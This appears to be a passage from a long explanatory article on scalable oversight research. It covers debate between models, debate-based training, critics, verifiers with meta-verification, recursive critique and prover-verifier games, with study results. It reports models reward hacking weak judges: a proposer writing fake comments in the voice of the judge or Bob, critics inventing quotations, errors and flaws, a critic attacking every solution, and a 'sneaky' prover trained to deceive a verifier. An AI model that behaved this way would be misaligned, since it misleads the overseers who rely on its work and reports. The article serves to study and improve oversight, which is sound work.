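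When the copies could discuss the question without having to agree, those in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time and those in the majority 8%. In panels of three, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one 18% of the time. But in panels of seven that mixed models from different companies, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different personas, so the mixture of models may not explain the improvement.

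### Why the results differ

Elasky and colleagues found their largest gains with the most capable model judges, while Carro and colleagues found clearer gains for people than for models. The tasks explain part of the difference. When a critic finds an input that breaks a program, the judge can test it. In a debate about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, one of Carro's debaters cited Concorde's commercial service and the American ban on such flights. The other debater, writing at the same time without seeing that argument, told the judge, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Judges who had already heard of Concorde did not need the debate, and the others had to decide which debater sounded more credible, because neither debater could show them a source.

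Carro's debates were also free-form. Apart from a word limit and a requirement to keep to one line of reasoning, the debaters could argue as they liked. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on this kind of debate. This format can favour dishonest debaters. According to *Writeup*, a report on early free-form debate experiments, they dodged questions and often steered the conversation away from the weak parts of their case.

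The studies also differ in whether debaters could choose a side. Elasky's critic could agree with the proposer, so its disagreement was a sign that something was wrong. Carro's debaters had to defend the statements the researchers gave them, one of which was always false, so the judge could learn only from their arguments and not from which side each debater took. Assigned sides are a harder test and closer to the situation debate is meant for, in which one debater may be trying to mislead the judge.

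The difference in ability between judge and debater may also matter. Kenton's 2024 results suggest that debate helps most when this difference is moderate. A judge as capable as the debaters has little to learn from them, while a much weaker one cannot follow their arguments. Carro and colleagues think this could explain why debate did not help Claude Sonnet 4, which may be too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5, or the small open models, which may be too weak. The explanation fits their human judges less well, because debate helped people even though the researchers assume that people are further behind the debaters than most of the models are. It is also tentative, because they did not deliberately vary the difference in ability. In Elasky's experiment, the judge's general ability did not predict whether debate would help, but the critic's advantage over the judge at checking solutions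 did.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports that judges with greater general ability performed better in debates, while more capable debaters scored no better than weaker ones. This suggests that a capable judge could keep up with increasingly persuasive debaters. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions did not get harder as the models improved, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers.

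## What happens when models are trained by debate

Training debaters on a judge's verdicts rewards them for the judge's mistakes as well, so both debaters can learn to cause more of them. A critic that helps the judge early in training may therefore be misleading it by the end. When existing models debate without further training, a mistake by the judge affects only one verdict.

### The training loop

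In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a version of debate in which one model plays two roles. As Alice, it writes a solution to a maths problem. Then, under a different prompt, it plays Bob, who reads the solution and writes a short critique. Both can reason privately before writing, and the judge and the other player see only the finished text.

The judge is a weaker model whose weights don't change during training. It reads the whole exchange and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward $r$ is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is $1-r$, so if she gets six of the eight votes, her reward is 0.75 and his is 0.25.

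The training algorithm learns from these rewards by comparing different versions of the same turn. It picks a turn at random, keeps everything before it fixed, and has the model write it several times. Each version leads to its own verdict, and the algorithm makes the better-rewarded versions more likely. In a two-turn debate, about half of the training is on solutions and half on critiques, and both change the same weights.

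After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a highly motivated lawyer who argues against every solution, good or bad. They accept that Bob may lie, as long as his pressure improves Alice's answers.

In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first success with debate training. After a small Llama model learned to win debates about stories hidden from the judge, the judge's accuracy on the model's debates rose by four percentage points. Training the model to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such gain.

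The researchers assigned those debaters the answers they defended, so that experiment, unlike the DeepMind one, could not show whether debate improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

### Training with and without a critic

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The policy trained on half of them and was tested on the other half, the validation set. The judge itself solved 65.6% of the training problems and 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below the judge's accuracy and soon passed it.

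Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two alternatives. In one, the judge saw only Alice's solution, as in ordinary RLAIF. In the other, a program rewarded Alice for matching the true answer, which gave a rough upper limit.

They measured the judge's quality by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the true ones:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{N_{\text{accepted}} \cdot N_{\text{rejected}} \cdot N_{\text{right}} \cdot N_{\text{wrong}}}}$$

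$TP$ and $FP$ count the right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and $FN$ and $TN$ count the right and wrong ones it rejects. Each $N$ is the total number of solutions of the kind named. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the solutions are right scores 0.

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a decline in the judge's MCC during training. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of the right ones and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is about 0.61. If the policy then learns to write so persuasively that the judge accepts all 70 right solutions and 27 wrong ones, the MCC drops to about 0.27. The judge's accuracy falls only from 84% to 73%, because most solutions are right. The MCC also falls when a judge starts rejecting right solutions, so a decline can reveal misleading arguments from a critic as well as from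 a proposer.

At its peak, the policy solved 72.63% of the validation problems after training against the judge alone, 74.74% after debate and 77.30% after training on true answers. The performance gap recovered by debate is therefore

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

The paper puts the probability that debate's peak is really the higher one at 99.87%, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. There were also only three runs without debate, four with it and one with true answers.

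### Why the gain of two points matters less

Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened after accuracy peaked than about the peak itself. Without a critic, accuracy peaked early and then fell while the reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's MCC took much longer to fall.

Developers who train against the judge alone can get 72.6% only if they stop at the right moment. To find that moment, they need true answers, which they could train on directly if they had them. Comparing the two peaks therefore makes training without debate look better than it would be in practice. When nobody can measure accuracy on a task, a method that stays near its peak is more useful than one that peaks only briefly.

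In the runs without a critic, Alice learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or Bob, who was not taking part. By 30% through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a secretary receives letters 1 to 9 in order during the day, each placed on top of the pile, and types the top letter whenever there is time. The task was to count the possible typing orders after lunch, given that letter 8 was finished by then. Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and answered 128. The correct count is 704, because letter 9 may arrive later in the afternoon or may already have been typed before lunch. Alice wrote in her solution that "Bob can't find flaws" and called the problem an "easy win". The judge repeated her reasoning and accepted the answer.

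These habits did not develop under debate, though Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped. He also learned to quibble about the wording of the problem, but this seldom won him a majority of the votes. In one debate, Alice minimised an expression by assuming that a quantity could reach its lower bound. Bob objected that it could not, and the judge worked through the algebra and ruled against her.

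Irving and colleagues had worried that self-play might cycle, with each side forgetting skills it no longer needed. To check, Kenton and colleagues matched Alice at each stage of training against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved for roughly the first 40% of training and Bob for the first 25%, with no clear cycles. The compared versions were never more than 5% of the training run apart, so the test could have missed a slow cycle.

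When the policy was trained on true answers, its reward was much higher on the training problems than on the validation problems, but the difference was small when the judge supplied the reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that mathematical skill is partly specific to each kind of problem, while a trick that fools the judge tends to work on all kinds. If so, the policy could learn a trick from a few training problems on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it everywhere.

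The researchers do not know why debate keeps the judge's verdicts reliable, or why accuracy levels off below what training with true answers achieves. Debate also makes training less efficient. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

To test how much the result depends on the judge, Kenton and colleagues weakened it by stopping it from reasoning before it voted and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge could hardly solve the problems itself. Training by debate still beat training without a critic, and adding a rebuttal by Alice made the judge's MCC more stable and the solutions more accurate. With the rebuttal, training with the weakened judge produced a policy nearly as accurate as training with the normal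 judge and two turns.

A rebuttal showed no benefit in preliminary tests with the normal judge. This fits the 2024 training experiment, in which judges were just as accurate after one turn of debate as after two. A rebuttal may help only a judge that a critic can easily mislead.

In debates before the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the question. Alice answered in bold type and capitals and accused Bob of bad faith. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal, perhaps because it had two conflicting accounts of the same step.

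### Models told to mislead

In a further test, Alice's prompt told her to give a convincing but wrong answer. Her accuracy was very low at first, and one response revealed the instruction with the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then raised her accuracy to about the same peak as before, both with and without debate, and the judge was again more reliable with debate. Apparently, solving the problem was an easier way to win votes than defending a false answer.

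In another test with the weakened judge, the researchers told Bob to argue for the wrong verdict. He made up arithmetic errors, and training did not stop this. The judge's verdicts got worse, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did when Bob had no such instruction.

Kenton and colleagues call this a mild stress test. Training can easily override an instruction in a prompt, and a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might behave differently. The rewards also overrode good instructions. One of Bob's prompts told him to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but later he rarely conceded and ended up with the same habits as a Bob whose prompt told him to attack.

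### The critic's word limit

Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited how much the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to accept long critiques regardless of their content. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, prevented the collapse.

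Bob has an advantage because he sees the solution before he writes, while Alice has to prepare for any possible attack. Some advantage is intended, since it forces Alice to write a solution that can survive criticism. But if Bob can win more easily by sounding certain than by finding an error, training will teach him to sound certain. Even with the limits, he used bold type and capitals and announced "catastrophic" flaws. Kenton and colleagues therefore expect players trained by debate to end up exploiting the judge unless developers restrict them. Guan and Hou found a related problem in prover-estimator debate, where models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator.

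A word limit reduces padding, but it is a crude remedy because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

Bob's reward levelled off early, so the researchers tested whether he was unable to recognise errors. They froze Alice and trained Bob alone, using true answers. He learned to say whether her answer was correct reasonably well when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. Bob can therefore identify a wrong answer and still fail to convince the judge. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for him to learn from, or too hard to shift.

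Several simpler remedies also failed:

- Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness.
- Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, and the later decline was steeper.
- Allowing draws, or using an existing model as a critic that never learned, did no better than having no critic.

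### When the judge rejects correct work

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with that of Wells and colleagues, who also trained a model to debate maths problems in 2026. The solutions improved there too, but the judge got worse. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In the longer version of the debate, the proposer gave a solution, the critic replied, the proposer answered and the critic spoke last.

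With the weak judge, debate produced more accurate solutions than training against the judge alone, but less accurate ones than training on true answers. After about 50 steps of the longer version, the judge's verdicts deteriorated sharply, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to call every solution incomplete or inadequate, whatever its quality. It also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then attack the solution in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer respond. The verdicts of a stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, also deteriorated, but more slowly.

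Each version was run only once, and the researchers put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for its competitor. Kenton and colleagues add that the policy could already solve most of the problems before training. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). Some of the gain might then come from learning to work within that limit.

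### Choosing the best of twenty

Reinforcement learning is expensive, and a change to the rules of debate may require a new training run. In 2026, Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, simulated training without changing any weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker Qwen model then read the exchange and estimated how likely each solution was to be correct.

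They then calculated what would happen if the proposer drew $n$ of its 50 solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and submitted the one with the highest score. If a solution ranks $k$th from the bottom, the probability that it wins is

$$\left(\frac{k}{50}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{50}\right)^n$$

The top solution has a 2% chance of being selected when $n$ is 1 and a 33% chance when $n$ is 20. Raising $n$ therefore imitates training a policy to get higher scores from the judge. The researchers can also raise $n$ for the critic, selecting the critique that lowers the score most, and can adjust the two values separately.

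On ten programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the score but lowered the share of correct solutions. Adding a critic reversed this decline in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Using the critic's most damaging critique instead of a random one made no significant difference, and optimising the rebuttal brought no measurable gain.

The full experiment had 28 questions, including visual puzzles and proofs in Lean. Rebuttals also helped on the puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs. When the proposer instead got as much extra text for reasoning as the debate used, the results did not match the debate's gains on the programming questions and puzzles, so extra computation alone does not explain those gains.

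A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped considerably, while looking for the strongest critique mostly did not. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the judge several chances to notice an error, and an opponent that is trying to win may add little.

The effect varied between questions. On five of the ten programming questions, a stronger critic did help, usually by finding an input on which the program failed. One question asked for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network, and the solution used an incorrect formula. For a star with two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6 as the answer and described this as a match. A strong critique gave the answer as 4, and the judge's estimated probability that the solution was correct fell to zero.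 The correct answer is 5, so the strong critique was right to reject the formula but miscalculated the answer.

### Does the critic have to learn?

The three experiments differ in ways that make their results hard to combine:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room to improve | Started just below 66%; true answers led to 77% | Little, apart from the limit on reasoning | Main questions chosen so that the model was right at most 60% of the time |
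| Last speaker | Critic, or proposer when there is a rebuttal | Critic | Critic, or proposer when there is a rebuttal |
| Measure of success | Accurate solutions and a stable judge | Accurate solutions | Accuracy of the chosen solutions |
| What happened to the critic | Exploited the judge until its critiques were kept short | Learned to attack everything | Gained little from optimisation |

Wells and colleagues succeeded in getting accurate solutions, but their result counts as reward hacking under DeepMind's definition because the judge's verdicts became less accurate. Speaking last makes it easier to exploit the judge, but it cannot fully explain the result, since Bob also spoke last in DeepMind's successful two-turn debates. The word limit and a more capable judge may explain the difference, though no experiment has varied these one at a time.

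DeepMind and Arcadia Alignment disagree more directly about whether a critic that never learns is useful. It was no help in DeepMind's preliminary runs but provided nearly all the benefit at Arcadia Alignment. Choosing among 50 existing solutions can only find tricks the proposer already uses occasionally, whereas reinforcement learning can develop new ones over many updates, including ones that work on every question. A fixed critic cannot adapt to these new tricks. Arcadia Alignment's critics also wrote without private reasoning and often listed several false objections before reaching a real one, which may have made the judge distrust them.

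*RLAC* (2025) supports the view that the critic should keep learning, though in a different kind of game. A model writes a short biography, and a critic names one fact that it expects to be wrong. A program then checks that fact against Wikipedia. If the fact is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the writer gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. The critic gets nothing for challenging a correct fact, because there is no judge it could persuade.

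With a fixed critic, the writer learned to state fewer facts. Its biographies contained about 18 correct facts on average, compared with 20 before training and 22 when the critic was also trained. The share of stated facts that were correct was about the same under both critics (82.5% and 81.7%), so measuring only that share would have missed the difference. In a similar experiment on programming, the share of a fixed critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42% to 34% over three rounds, but it stayed above 39% when the critic was also trained.

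### Does a misleading critic matter?

Developers who discard the critic after training might not mind that it lies. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The critic then learns to call every solution wrong, and those rates fall to 40% and 10%. The judge's accuracy drops from 78% to 50%, but a right solution still earns four times as much as a wrong one on average, so the proposer still has an incentive to be right. The algorithm that Wells and colleagues used also compares each solution's reward with the average for the same question, so a critic that lowers every reward by the same amount doesn't affect the proposer's training.

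That works only while right solutions keep an advantage over wrong ones. If the critic wins every time, no solution gets any reward and the proposer can't learn. If the critic's bluffs work better against right solutions than wrong ones, training pushes the proposer towards errors. The collapse in DeepMind's runs without a word limit shows that the problem occurs in practice.

A misleading critic may do harm in other ways. Alice and Bob share their weights, so the model that developers deploy as Alice has also learned to invent quotations as Bob. Kenton and colleagues hope debate will prevent models from learning a general willingness to cheat from mistakes in their rewards, but Bob's rewards contain such mistakes as well. Nobody has measured whether what the model learns as Bob affects its behaviour as Alice outside the game. Separate weights would reduce the risk but double the memory needed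 for training. A critic that often raises false alarms would also be of little use to developers who wanted to run debates after deployment to catch bad behaviour.

### Tasks without a right answer

Mathematics suits debate in some respects. DeepMind's judge could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself and test many of Bob's objections by redoing the algebra. It couldn't use calculation to check whether a research plan is promising or a summary is fair, so it would find it harder to tell persuasive nonsense from a sound objection. Bob seldom won by quibbling about wording in mathematics, but he might often win that way when a question is ambiguous.

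Mathematics may be the harder case in another respect, because Alice's final answer could be right even if her reasoning contained a mistake. When the reasoning is itself the product, as in a research report, one serious error may justify a lower score.

Testing this requires a substitute for true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest training small models and evaluating the results with a more powerful judge that isn't used in training. But models have learned to write text that also fools stronger judges they never trained against, so agreement with the powerful judge would be weaker evidence than an answer key.

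*RLAC* offers a way to train without a judge on tasks where no one can check the whole answer but someone can check individual claims. In its largest biography test, the share of correct facts rose from 65% to 89%. A method that checked every fact reached 87% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. The gain depended on the checker. When the researchers replaced its verdicts with random ones, the model writing the biographies was slightly less accurate than before training. Where no encyclopedia or test program can settle a critic's claim, another model would have to check it.

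## Critiques of critiques and verifiers that check verifiers

A critic makes the judge's work easier only if checking a reported flaw takes less skill than finding it. Researchers first tested this with people who read models' critiques, and later with models that check other models' critiques.

### Real flaws and invented ones

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries. Paid reviewers read a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and listed every flaw they could find. When they also saw up to eight critiques from a model, they listed about 50% more flaws.

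The extra criticisms might have been wrong, so the researchers had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's help. The people who wrote the summaries judged a similar share of criticisms valid in both cases, 73% without help and 71% with it. But reviewers made more criticisms with help, so they also made more invalid ones, roughly 0.4 per summary instead of 0.2.

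In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described each one, so raters knew what a good critique should mention. CriticGPT found more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code by hand, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On errors that ChatGPT made on its own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

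CriticGPT's critiques also included imaginary bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people's did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to mention both real and imaginary bugs. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by favouring longer or shorter critiques, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques, often by deleting comments, caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

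In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second reviewers rated such answers that poorly 6% of the time. Many of the problems were probably real, but reviewers who believed a plausible but invented problem would also have lowered their ratings. McAleese and colleagues warned that critics might remove some human biases from the labels but add new, consistent ones, which are the kind of error that models learn to exploit in training.

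Somebody therefore has to check the critic. Saunders and colleagues had already trained their model to predict whether a person would find a critique valid and helpful. They tried using those predictions to tell an honest summary from a misleading one, by picking the summary whose best critique seemed less helpful. On this fairly easy task, asking the model directly whether each summary had a flaw was more accurate, however many critiques it wrote for the first method.

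### Is a critique easier to check than the work?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the work itself, and that each further level is easier again. For example, a critique of a long proof identifies the steps that matter, so whoever checks the critique can concentrate on them.

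They tested this with 32 graduates on five multiple-choice exams of 64 questions each. Two people answered a question and explained their reasoning. A critic read both answers and gave their own, with reasons. A second-level critic read two of these critiques and the original answers, then answered the question. In two of the exams, a third-level critic did the same with two second-level critiques. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

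| Exam | First answers | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| Maths | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | not tested |
| Picture puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | not tested |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | not tested |

Accuracy rose at every level, including the third. But each second-level answer rests on five people's work, so some of the rise could come from the extra effort. Wen and colleagues therefore compared the second level with a majority vote among first-level critics that took about the same total effort. Against that vote, the second level's advantage shrank to between 0 and 4 percentage points, averaging 1.6, or one question in 64. The third level beat the best vote of equal effort by 3.9 points in English and 2.6 in maths, or about two questions in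 each exam.

The experiment also did not directly measure whether people could tell valid criticisms from invalid ones. They answered the exam question at every level, and may have done better because they had seen more attempts at it.

In the second experiment, people checked the work of two Qwen models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, on questions that the models answered better than the people did. The models wrote every step except the last.

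| Exam and model | People alone | Checking the model's answers | Checking its critiques | Checking its critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Maths, 72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

In ten of the twelve comparisons, people were more accurate than the model outputs they were checking, by up to 8.6 points. That is encouraging for oversight, since these people could not have matched the model on their own. But the last level lowered their accuracy in three of the four cases.

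When models did all the work, critiques at any level seldom improved much on the first answers. On maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model often got wrong, accuracy rose from 31.7% for first answers to 34.6% with one level of critique, 35.2% with two and 35.9% with three. For Gemma 2 9B on hard science questions, it rose from 19.7% to 24.4% with one level, then fell to 22.6% with two and stayed there with three. These small models had not been trained for the task.

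### Training a verifier to report real flaws

In November 2025, Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeekMath-V2*, which describes how they trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. A proof usually has no final answer to compare with a key, so another model, the verifier, read each proof and supplied the reward.

The verifier lists the problems it finds and then gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal error. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs on the same scale. If they gave a proof the score $s$ and the verifier gave it $s'$, the verifier's score reward was

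$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

The researchers multiplied this by a format reward, $R_{\text{format}}$, which was 1 if the verifier laid out its analysis and score as instructed and 0 otherwise.

A verifier can earn this reward without finding the real error. Suppose the mathematicians gave a proof a score of 0 because it divides by a quantity that can be zero. A verifier that misses this error but wrongly objects to a sound step elsewhere also gives the proof 0, and earns the full reward. This training teaches the verifier to predict scores, and it may learn to invent reasons for them.

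Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with meta-verification, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Mathematicians rated a set of the verifier's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those ratings. Its rating became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

If every flaw an analysis reports is imaginary, $R_{\text{meta}}$ should be 0, and the verifier gets no reward even if its score is exactly right. The researchers also trained the verifier on the mathematicians' ratings, so that one model could do both jobs.

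With the new reward, the meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs the verifier had not trained on, while the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the verifier was trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, so the rise may partly reflect learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Ratings from mathematicians who did not know which analyses came from the improved verifier would be better evidence.

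The meta-verifier also checks only for invented flaws, not missed ones. Its instructions are to treat an analysis that reports no flaws as reasonable, "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. The penalty for missing a flaw comes from $R_{\text{score}}$, which depends on the mathematicians' scores.

### Rewarding a model for admitting its mistakes

The model that wrote the proofs, the generator, tended to declare its own work correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues made it grade each proof after writing it, and rewarded both parts:

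$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \left(0.76\, R_Y + 0.24\, R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}\right)$$

$R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_{\text{score}}$ now measures how close the generator's own grade is to the verifier's, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the generator's self-analysis. If the format is right and that rating is 1, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own grade | Reward |
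|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator earns the most reward by writing a good proof or, if it cannot, by reporting what is wrong with its proof. However, the formula rewards agreement with the verifier even when the verifier is wrong, so if both miss a flaw, the generator still earns the full reward for its assessment.

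### Labelling proofs without mathematicians

As the generator improved, its errors became more subtle, and the verifier needed new labelled proofs to learn from. Having mathematicians label them took too long, so Shao and colleagues automated the work:

1. The verifier writes $n$ separate analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the model makes $m$ meta-verification checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
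3. If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If none of the analyses finds a flaw that survives the checks, the proof gets the label 1. Any other proof goes to a mathematician, or the researchers discard it.

Suppose $n$ is 8, $m$ is 5 and $k$ is 2. Three analyses give a proof a score of 0, and for two of them, at least three of the five checks confirm the reported flaws. The proof then gets the label 0. If the checks had confirmed the flaws reported by only one of the three, the proof would have gone to a mathematician or been dropped.

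This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure. The system still depended on mathematicians, who scored the first proofs, rated the analyses used to train the meta-verifier, and marked the final results. They judged that the finished model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These marks are much stronger evidence than the rise from 0.85 to 0.96, but they are for the whole system and do not show how much meta-verification contributed.

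For the hardest problems, the model revised its proofs until one passed 64 separate analyses or it had made 16 rounds of revisions. Repeating the analysis helps catch flaws that the verifier sometimes notices, but not flaws it cannot recognise. If a proof's only flaw is one the verifier cannot recognise, the labelling procedure would give the proof the label 1, and the next verifier would learn to accept the flaw.

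### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The benchmark *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) measured how often verifiers reach the right verdict without a good reason. Experts marked the errors in 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral problems. Models then had to decide whether each proof was valid and explain why.

Kong and colleagues scored the models by balanced F1. If a model accepts a share $a$ of the valid proofs and rejects a share $b$ of the invalid ones, its balanced F1 is

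$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A model that accepts everything scores 0. One version of the score uses only the verdicts, and the other counts a verdict only if the explanation also matches the experts' notes. The table gives percentages for five of the eleven models.

| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reasons | Balanced F1, verdicts only | Balanced F1, reasons checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
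| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6 | 55.8 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0 | 39.1 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7 | 32.0 | 55.0 | 47.9 |

When reasons counted, no model's balanced F1 exceeded 65.1, and scores fell by 9.0 points on average. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections had a wrong or incomplete explanation. Tests that score only verdicts therefore overstate how good verifiers are, and a reward based only on verdicts has the loophole that DeepSeek tried to close. Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier, which rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs when rewarded for verdicts alone and 72.1% when rewarded for reasons as well. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is a few proofs.

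gpt-oss-120b checked the explanations. It had nearly the lowest score as a verifier, but its ratings of other models' explanations agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time because it could compare each explanation with the experts' notes, which served as an answer key. DeepSeek's meta-verifier learned from experts' ratings but has no expert notes on the proof in question, so we can infer little about its reliability from the 96.7% figure.

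Checking a critique without an answer key is harder. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), models read arguments about whether a program was correct. The best model identified whether an argument reached the right verdict with an F1 score of 0.97. It correctly explained the argument's mistake 77% of the time when the verdict was wrong, but only 40% of the time when the verdict was right for the wrong reasons. Human programmers managed 60% and 26%, so some of the questions may not have had a clear answer. Still, the 40% result matters because a meta-verifier has to catch analyses that pair the right score with an invented flaw.

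How much a verifier's objections need checking also depends on the verifier. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, had a model check each proof several times and rejected the proof if any check reported a flaw. This worked better than a majority vote, which hardly improved on a single check. They then reviewed a sample of apparent false alarms, in which the method rejected a proof that human graders had marked as correct:

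| Verifier | Serious error that graders had missed | Minor error | Invented flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

A filter for invented flaws would be essential for the small Qwen model, but most of the stronger models' "false alarms" were real errors, which a meta-verifier trained on the graders' labels might have rejected. The samples are small and the researchers were judging their own method, but the result suggests that human labels become a less reliable standard as verifiers improve.

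### Solutions that a small model can check

Another approach is to make the work itself easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller verifier could judge, using grade-school maths problems. They wanted the prover to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and the verifier to reject any wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write.

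Training happens in rounds. The verifier first learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers. The prover then learns a "helpful" role, rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a "sneaky" role, rewarded for wrong solutions that convince it. In the next round, a new verifier trains on solutions from all the earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, and the prover has to convince this better-prepared verifier.

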